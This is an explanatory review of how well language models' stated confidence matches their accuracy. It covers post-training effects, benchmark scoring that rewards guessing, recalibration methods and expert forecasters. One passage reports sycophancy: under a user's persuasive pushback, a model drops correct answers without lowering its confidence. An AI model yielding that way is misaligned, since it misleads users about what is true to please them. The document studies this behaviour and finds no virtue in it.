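Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even in mathematics, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. When base models reasoned first on the mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a modest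 share of the replies.

In a further experiment to test the mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The better the add-on could learn this, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

The result applies only to questions that resemble the training text. A model trained on text learns how often people write an answer, which can differ from how often the answer is true. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also studied only sampled answers, so the confidence a base model states in writing, such as "90% sure", may still be badly calibrated. None of their four datasets includes questions about future events.

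### What post-training changes

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. A small calculation shows why this need not preserve calibration. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, and the model gives A in a share s of its replies. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

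which is highest at s = 1. The average log score is 0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model to give A every time, and its sample agreement rises to 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. The theory does not rule out calibration after reinforcement learning, but it no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model, and the second was also trained to imitate example replies, using the same kind of loss as the base model's training. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. It was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. These three models are fairly old and belong to a single family, but many of the other post-trained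 models in the study were also miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

Developers could show how much calibration each model loses in post-training by publishing figures from before and after. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented how training on human feedback affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in some later reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models have appeared since their review.

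### Why tests reward guessing

Another proposed cause is how benchmarks are scored. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025), who observe that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. For example, on a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 answers and has no idea about the rest scores 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70 on average if it guesses the other 40, but only 60 if it answers "I don't know" to them.

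A penalty for wrong answers can remove the advantage of guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 1/3, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average. With k = 3, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalize confident errors more than "I don't know".

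The argument explains well why models answer when they should abstain. It explains inflated confidence less well, because a benchmark that measures only accuracy doesn't score the stated probability. A model could guess every time and give each guess a 25% probability without lowering its score. Training that discourages "I don't know" could still inflate stated probabilities if it also discourages other expressions of doubt. Developers can instead reward models for the accuracy of their stated probabilities, as discussed later with other training methods.

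### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

The probabilities that language models state are too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

The gap depends on how hard the questions are. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and reading comprehension, where they scored much higher, every model except the smallest was underconfident. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The nine-point gap therefore partly reflects the mix of tests, and subtracting nine points from every stated probability would worsen the underconfidence on easier questions.

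Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability for each guess, so the test avoids noise from individual outcomes. For the one-year range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The stated probability therefore rose by only 46 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, while the actual probability rose by 82.

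Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. Difficulty directly changes how often a model is right, but the model's confidence follows that change only imperfectly, so it stays too close to the middle. This would produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones even in a model that is not overconfident in general. They also suggest that post-training may raise confidence on all questions if raters prefer replies that sound confident. The hard-easy effect is a particular problem for questions whose answers nobody can yet check, such as open mathematical conjectures, because these are among the hardest.

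Models also favour round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Michael and colleagues see this as imitation of people, who round in the same way. Rounding alone does little harm. Rounding otherwise perfect probabilities to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score. The harm is greater when a model uses so few values that its right and wrong answers get almost the same probability.

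### Fifteen models and one volunteer

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models through a set of four-option questions three times each. Brier scores varied widely, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (the best) to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the worst). Someone who picked an option at random and always gave 25% as their confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the models scored worse than that.

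The comparison with guessing is a little misleading, because those five models got between 55% and 69% of the answers right. It is again more informative to compare each model with a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.220, so its confidence carried useful information. Flash-Lite's stated confidence made its score 0.120 worse than the 0.247 it would have scored with a constant forecast. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

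A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", like the one about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. The models were underconfident on these. They tended to give 25%, but the stronger ones were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret 25% as the models' default for "I don't know". The prompt may be partly responsible, since it defines 25 as "guessing randomly among the 4 options". Some kiosk colours are more common than others, so a sensible guess can be right more than 25% of the time even when the model can't know the answer.

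The human volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right, compared with 92% of the spatial puzzles and 88% of the calculations. The volunteer came third on the Brier score and had a lower ECE (0.053) than any model. GPT-5 with its standard reasoning effort had the lowest ECE of the models, at 0.067. With 200 questions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Confident errors in document searches

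A test from September 2026 used newer models and a task closer to office work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six developers a folder of invented financial documents and tools for searching it. Most of the 41 questions required linking facts from several documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files in the folder and three times with irrelevant files added.

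With only the relevant files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. With the full folder, it gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in these averaged 98.4%, but 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated in the same range of confidence. With the relevant files, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. With the full folder, its confidence averaged 93.5% and 88.9% were right.

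Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a confidence of 80% or more. No model declined to answer, but the scoring gave them no incentive to decline.

Sánchez warns that the grading inflated the number of errors. The grading program looked for the expected text and could reject a correct answer in another form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added the missing forms, 46 answers, about 3% of the total, changed from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were defective. Another required a detail that it didn't ask for, which favoured the three models that included it. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80% or more fell from 72% to about 50%.

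The 16-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably too large. It is also imprecise. Even if the 123 answers were independent, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of seven or eight points, and three attempts at the same question are not independent. Sánchez, who works for a single company, was the study's only author, and he reviewed a sample of the grading himself without seeing which model had written each answer. Confident errors remained common under every scoring method he tried.

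### Confidence as a habit of the model

Sánchez also gave most of the models an easier quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same confidence as it did for the documents, but this time it was well calibrated because it got nearly everything right. Because of the hard-easy effect, the same stated confidence can look well or badly calibrated depending on how hard the questions are.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models a very different task. They had to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness with writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose the texts to go against stereotype, so the youngest writer's answer is the most formal. The table combines both studies. The averages for the document searches cover all answers with a stated confidence.

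| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, stated | GPT-5.6 Sol, right | Fable 5, stated | Fable 5, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |
| Matching texts to authors | 64% | 63% | 67% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on Lee's task, but its confidence was unrelated to whether a particular match was right (correlation −0.02). It behaved like the forecaster who gives every event a 30% probability. Across the six models, the correlation ranged from +0.12 for Fable 5 to −0.27 for GPT-4o, an older model that tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

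Models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, while the standard deviation within each model was only 5 to 13 points. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a better guide to which model answered than to whether the answer is right.

LifeEval gives some independent evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in confidence. Ten of its 11 models had accuracy between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.

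However, Lee's result probably doesn't hold for most questions. The study used only three texts, and a model that misreads one is likely to misread it every time, so the more than one thousand sessions provide few independent tests. On ordinary trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones very well. A user who knows how well a model's confidence has matched its accuracy on similar questions can use its stated probabilities, but comparing two models' raw probabilities is unwise.

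### Wording, ownership and persuasion

Stated confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as the wording of the prompt in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues. Wording can change accuracy too, as when Fable 5's fell from 94% to 69% after Lee introduced the three texts as answers from a community college biology exam. A model that is well calibrated on one version of a prompt may therefore be miscalibrated on another.

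A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. They attribute this to the conversational format. The results of methods such as P(True), which ask a model to judge an answer, therefore depend partly on whose answer the prompt says it is.

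A user who argues back can make calibration much worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models a question and then sent a message meant to persuade them to change their answer. They computed the ECE separately for the first and second replies. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three sets of factual questions were:

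| Questions | Token likelihood, first reply | Token likelihood, second reply | Stated confidence, first reply | Stated confidence, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| SciQ | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.321 |
| Natural Questions | 0.241 | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.511 |

The model abandoned right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones, and its confidence did not fall accordingly. In 23.7% of the conversations in which its token likelihood rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang, Li and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that training on human feedback can strengthen this tendency. The model's preference for its own answers may add to the problem, because once it switches, the new answer is also its own.

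These experiments used three open models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models did not all respond the same way. The ECE of Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence on Natural Questions fell only from 0.481 to 0.474. The messages were also deliberately persuasive, so the results show how calibration can change under pressure, not how it changes over an ordinary conversation.

### Whether size and reasoning help

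ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and larger models are usually more accurate. ECE gives a less consistent picture:

| Larger and smaller model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103 and 0.145 | 0.069 and 0.096 |
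| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149 and 0.183 | 0.141 and 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 0.191 and 0.251 | 0.124 and 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite | 0.103 and 0.367 | 0.086 and 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.213 and 0.227 | 0.198 and 0.188 |

The larger model has the better Brier score in all five comparisons but the better ECE in only three. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration over meanings in base models, although they note that earlier studies found larger base models to be better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

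The evidence that reasoning improves calibration is stronger, at least for stated probabilities. On LifeEval, the average ECE was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. DeepSeek's two models are a useful comparison because they share a base model. The reasoning model, R1, had an ECE of 0.031, while the chat model, V3, had 0.124. However, LifeEval may be unusually favourable to reasoning, because a model that has learned roughly how mortality rises with age can calculate the probability, and few other questions allow that.

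On *Confidence Bench*, more reasoning brought a smaller gain. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The low-effort score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, so even the improvement from low to standard effort is uncertain. Two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, scored 0.131 and 0.133, better than the full model with low effort. That comparison is not quite fair, because Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, many of them about copyrighted texts. The benchmark scores such cases as random guesses with 25% confidence.

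Reasoning can also improve one readout of a model's confidence while making another worse. It was associated with better stated probabilities on LifeEval, but it made sample agreement less calibrated when base models worked through mathematics problems.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated either. The gap between confidence and accuracy on Lee's task fell from 60 points for GPT-4o to 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two years later. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. But DeepSeek V4, another recent model, was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on *Confidence Bench* than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Lee suggests that calibration improves when a developer trains for it, not simply because a model is newer or larger. These comparisons fit that explanation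 but can't confirm it, because none of them varies only the training.

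## Correcting probabilities after the model has given them

A recalibration map replaces each stated probability p with a corrected value g(p) and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a map for Eternis-Forecaster would turn its stated 93% into about 70%. The developer fits g using only the model's stated probabilities for past cases and the known outcomes, so the method also works for closed models. The developer has to test the map on cases not used to fit it, because a flexible map will always look good on the cases it was fitted to.

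### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning is the simplest map. The developer sorts past forecasts into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and corrects each new forecast to the observed frequency in its bin:

g(p) = true cases in p's bin / all cases in p's bin

Each bin's value is estimated only from the cases in that bin. If the true frequency is 75%, an estimate from n cases has a standard error of 0.43/√n. A standard error of five percentage points therefore takes 75 cases per bin, or 750 for ten such bins. Reducing it to two points would take about 4,700 cases across the ten bins. More generally, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that reaching a calibration error of ε with B bins takes on the order of B/ε² cases.

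Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It finds the step function g that minimises the squared error Σ(g(p) − Y)² among all functions that never fall as p rises. The algorithm starts with a separate step for each stated probability, set at the observed frequency. Wherever a step is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two at their combined observed frequency, and it repeats this until no step goes down. Suppose a model stated 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% a hundred times each and was right 55, 66, 62 and 75 times. The 80% group did worse than the 70% group, so the two merge at 64%, and the corrected values are 55%, 64%, 64% and 75%.

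This flexibility requires more data. The error of isotonic regression generally shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a fixed set of bins.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling assumes a shape for the map and fits only two numbers. It works in log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

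g(p) = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the past cases. A slope a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, a slope above 1 pushes them away from it, and b moves them all up or down.

Take a model that is right 75% of the time when it says 90%, and 60% of the time when it says 70%. In log-odds, the stated values are 2.197 and 0.847, and the observed frequencies are 1.099 and 0.405. With only two stated values, the best fit is the line through both points:

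a = (1.099 − 0.405) / (2.197 − 0.847) ≈ 0.51

b = 1.099 − 0.5135 × 2.197 ≈ −0.03

A stated 99% has log-odds of 4.595. The map turns this into 0.5135 × 4.595 − 0.03 = 2.33, which is a probability of about 91%.

None of the past cases had a stated probability of 99%, so the corrected value of 91% assumes that the line continues that far. It is also less precise than the corrected value for a stated 90%. With 200 past cases at each of the two stated values, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 81% for a stated 90%, and from 79% to 97% for a stated 99%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by any positive slope, so developers usually cap the stated probabilities below 100% before correcting them.

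Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. It applies to a whole set of options with scores z₁ to z_K:

g_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number T, which the developer again chooses by minimising the log loss. Sampling temperature uses the same division, but here it changes the reported probabilities rather than the choice of tokens. The scores can be the logits of the option letters or the logarithms of the probabilities in a verbalised distribution. With T = 2, a distribution of 80%, 15% and 5% becomes 59%, 26% and 15%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

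For a yes-or-no probability, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. In the example above, T = 2 gives almost the same corrections, turning 90% into 75%, 70% into 60% and 99% into 91%. With the same 400 cases, the interval for the corrected 99% narrows to about 84% to 95%, provided the intercept really is zero.

According to Kumar and colleagues, both methods need on the order of 1/ε² cases, without the factor B. The theory does not give the constant, but the intervals above suggest that a few hundred cases are enough for a rough correction and that extreme forecasts need more.

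*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, found that simple maps worked well for correcting image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, histogram binning to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050. A generalisation of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters, fitted on 5,000 images, raised the ECE to 0.255.

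The lowest of these figures may understate the true calibration error, because, as Kumar and colleagues note, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. After Platt scaling, one image classifier had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a Platt curve, sorting its outputs into bins and reporting each bin's average output. These outputs vary much less within a bin than the zeros and ones that histogram binning averages, so the number of cases needed falls to the order of 1/ε² + B, where ε is the target calibration error and B is the number of bins. With 100 bins, the method's error on the same image set was a fifth of histogram binning's.

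### What a single map leaves unchanged

A map that always rises with p keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot change AUROC. (The flat steps of isotonic regression create ties, which can move it slightly.) Dai and colleagues fitted both kinds of map to event forecasts on 1,917 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Polymarket, a prediction market. They tested them on 1,614 questions that resolved later:

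| Model | AUROC: stated | Platt | isotonic | ECE: stated | Platt | isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.638 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 |

The maps removed much of the calibration error, and Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129, but the models became no better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Platt scaling may look worse here than it needs to because Dai and colleagues applied it to the stated probability rather than its log-odds. In that form, no choice of a and b leaves every forecast unchanged. For one model already trained to forecast, their Platt map raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.061, while isotonic regression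 lowered it to 0.037.

All of these maps apply the same transformation to every case, which *Local Calibration* (2021) describes as global. Suppose a model assigns 80% to each of its answers to 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the chemistry questions right. It is right 80% of the time overall, so a global map changes nothing, although the model is underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry. Correcting the subjects separately, to 95% and 65%, lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138. It also raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73, because the corrected probabilities rank history answers above chemistry answers.

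### Correcting each group separately

Multicalibration, or calibration within each of many groups, requires

P(Y = 1 | p, case in G) = p

for every probability p and every group G in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a question can count as economic, long-range and European at the same time. They must also be recognisable before the outcome is known.

The usual procedure searches for a combination of group and stated probability where the observed frequency differs from the forecast by more than some tolerance. It shifts those forecasts by the gap and searches again. If the combination makes up a share s of all cases and the gap is d, the shift lowers the Brier score by s × d². In the history and chemistry example, each of the two shifts lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011. Every shift above the tolerance lowers the score by at least some minimum amount, and the score cannot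 fall below zero, so the procedure must stop.

The difficulty is the amount of data needed. Twenty separate groups with ten probability bins each make 200 combinations. At 75 cases per combination, they need 15,000 resolved questions, about eight times as many as Dai and colleagues had for fitting. Overlapping groups can share cases, but filling ten bins for a group that makes up 1% of questions still takes about 75,000 questions overall. A developer who searches many combinations will also find some large gaps by chance, and so has to confirm the corrections on fresh cases.

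A cheaper compromise is to give each group only one number of its own. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this for a forecasting system that searches the web. (This is Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist Allan Murphy.) His questions came from nine sources, and the system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of statistical series. He added an offset δ_s for each source s:

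g(p) = σ(a · logit(p) + b + δ_s)

The fitting penalises large offsets, so a source with few cases stays close to the common map. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, the offsets performed slightly better than ordinary Platt scaling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration, even though the test somewhat favoured it because the fitting data could include the same question at another date.

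A calibrator can also read the question and learn from its wording where the model errs. The next section discusses one that Dai and colleagues trained partly on human forecasts.

### Why averages end up too close to 50%

Forecasters often average several forecasts of the same event, which cancels some of their errors. But the average tends to be too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each hold a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each rightly says 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. If the two people had the same piece of evidence, however, 75% would be correct. How far to move an average toward 0% or 100% therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

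Random error has a similar effect near the ends of the scale, because a forecast of 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasts, 99.3% and 72%, miss it by equal amounts in log-odds. Their ordinary average is 86%, while averaging their log-odds gives 95%. Averaging log-odds also reduces the effect of failed runs, which Murphy counts as 50%. One failure among five forecasts of 95% lowers the ordinary average by nine points and the log-odds average by four. However, the proof that an average's Brier score cannot be worse than the mean score of the individual runs covers only the ordinary average. In Murphy's experiments, averaging log-odds gave at most a small gain.

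The usual correction multiplies the log-odds of the average estimate by a constant greater than 1, which is Platt scaling without an intercept. It lowers the Brier score only if the observed frequency is closer to the new probability than to the old one. For instance, moving 70% to 81% lowers the score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, combined averaging with this correction. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents that search the news independently and each produce a forecast. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between them, searches further to settle them, and proposes a new forecast. If it reports high confidence in the change, its forecast replaces the average of the ten. The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns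 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. The constant comes from a theoretical study of how to combine experts' forecasts. Alur and colleagues chose it in advance to avoid fitting the system to its own test.

They measured the steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten had 0.1140. The supervisor lowered this to 0.1125. They also report, without mentioning the supervisor, that the √3 correction lowered the average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. On these figures, the correction lowered the score by 0.0064, more than averaging (0.0042) or the supervisor (0.0015), and it takes very little computation. But the full system's score is also 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once the correction is in place. When Murphy tried a similar supervisor,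 it did worse than a plain average.

Superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Their median forecast was also too cautious and would have scored best with a factor of 1.72. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111.

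Alur and colleagues say the correction is needed because the model hedges, which they suspect comes from training on human feedback. One of their two examples is persuasive. Asked whether a swimming record would survive for a month, the model answered 97%, even though it had estimated the risk of the record being broken at about 0.13% a week, which implies a chance of survival above 99%. In the other example, the model gave a probability of 60% to an event with a historical frequency of about 61%. The event happened, but that does not show that 60% was too low.

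Dai and colleagues found the opposite problem in single forecasts, which were overconfident. The two results are compatible, because averaging makes forecasts less extreme and the models also had different questions and evidence. But a developer who assumed hedging and applied a factor of √3 to overconfident forecasts would make them worse. Developers need data on the forecasts they are correcting to decide whether to make them more or less extreme.

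### When a fitted map stops working

All these methods require the cases used for fitting and the cases to be corrected to come from the same distribution, a condition Guo and colleagues state. Dai and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by applying their maps to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. On the Kalshi questions, Qwen3-32B's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression. Its uncorrected ECE had been about the same on the original questions (0.111), so comparing the two uncorrected values would not have revealed that the errors had changed. However, its accuracy was 80% on the original questions and 61% on Kalshi, which is a reason to expect different errors, given the hard-easy effect.

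A change of questions is not always so harmful. Alur and colleagues also fitted maps on a different forecasting benchmark and applied them to the ForecastBench questions:

| Map | Brier score, fitted on ForecastBench | Brier score, fitted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression about a seventh. The fixed factor of √3 did better than either map when they were fitted on other data. This suggests that a simple map is safer when the questions may change, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

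Replacing the model can also make the old map inaccurate. If the model in the Platt example is replaced by a version that is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%, the old map will still turn 90% into 75%, creating a 15-point error. Rewording the prompt can cause the same problem because it can shift both stated confidence and accuracy, as the experiments by Meyer and colleagues and by Lee showed. The developer therefore has to refit the map, or at least check it, after changing the model or the prompt.

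Checking the map takes time as well as data. Among 100 new cases that the map puts at 75%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4.3 points, so only a shift of nine points or more could be clearly distinguished from chance. For event forecasts, the developer must also wait for the questions to resolve, and by then the model or the kind of questions it is asked may have changed again. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list calibration under such shifts as an open problem. Methods that correct a model without labels, discussed later, would avoid the wait.

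## Expert judgements as the training signal

Experts can judge a case before anyone knows its outcome, so a developer can use their judgements to train a model on questions that have not resolved. But a model trained to agree with experts also learns their mistakes. The harm depends on how well calibrated the experts are, which varies widely between professions.

### How well calibrated experts are

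Weather forecasters have the best reputation for calibration. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) evaluated 1.4 million rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for 734 places over two years. The next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% better than a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain in the cool half of the year, and 36% better in the warm half. Miscalibration in the warm-season forecasts cancelled roughly a tenth of the gain from resolution.

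Even so, most of the probabilities failed a test of calibration. Warm-season forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the Service often published nothing when the chance was below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as 0%. The test is also very sensitive. With 10,000 forecasts of 40%, it rejects any observed frequency more than 1.3 percentage points from 40%, an error few people would notice in everyday use.

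When The Weather Channel, a commercial provider, gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. It also avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed the public would read them as a lack of knowledge. An expert's stated probability can therefore differ from what the expert believes, and a model trained on such forecasts would learn the stated probability.

Political experts have done much worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 of them for a book published in 2005. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, holding its position or losing ground at the next election. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and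 about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

Forecasts of similar events can be much better calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers. The competition ran for several years and was sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, which chose questions that were hard to predict. On average, the volunteers gave a probability of 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The largest errors were at the top of the scale. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, and forecasts of complete certainty, which made up 7.8% of the total, came true 84% of the time. The volunteers' ratings of their own expertise had little relation to their accuracy or calibration, so a developer can't find good labellers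 just by asking people how much they know.

Superforecasters were the most accurate participants in the same project. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites them, along with bridge players and weather forecasters, as evidence that good calibration is possible. Their median forecast was still too cautious on the ForecastBench questions, though individual superforecasters may not have been.

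Physicians can overestimate the probability of a disease by a factor of 50 or more. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the published evidence. For cervical cancer the median was 5% against 0.01%, and for colorectal cancer 5% against 0.06%.

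Doctors' confidence in their diagnoses is a weak guide to their accuracy too. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a study of hospital residents, differences in average accuracy accounted for only 3% of the variation in average confidence. That figure compares residents with one another, so it doesn't show whether each resident was less confident about the cases they got wrong. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes an earlier study in which doctors became more overconfident as cases got harder, much as language models do.

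### Why feedback matters

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between these groups. Suppose a forecaster says 70% when the true frequency is 60%. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 96 such forecasts have resolved. A weather forecaster who says 70% twice a week gets that many results within a year. A political analyst who makes ten such forecasts a year, each about an event five years away, would need about fifteen years to get them.

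Doctors may send a patient to a specialist and never hear the result, but the error in the breast cancer estimates is so large that even a short tally would be enough to reveal it. If the chance were really 10%, 50 such patients in a row would all be free of cancer only about one time in 200.

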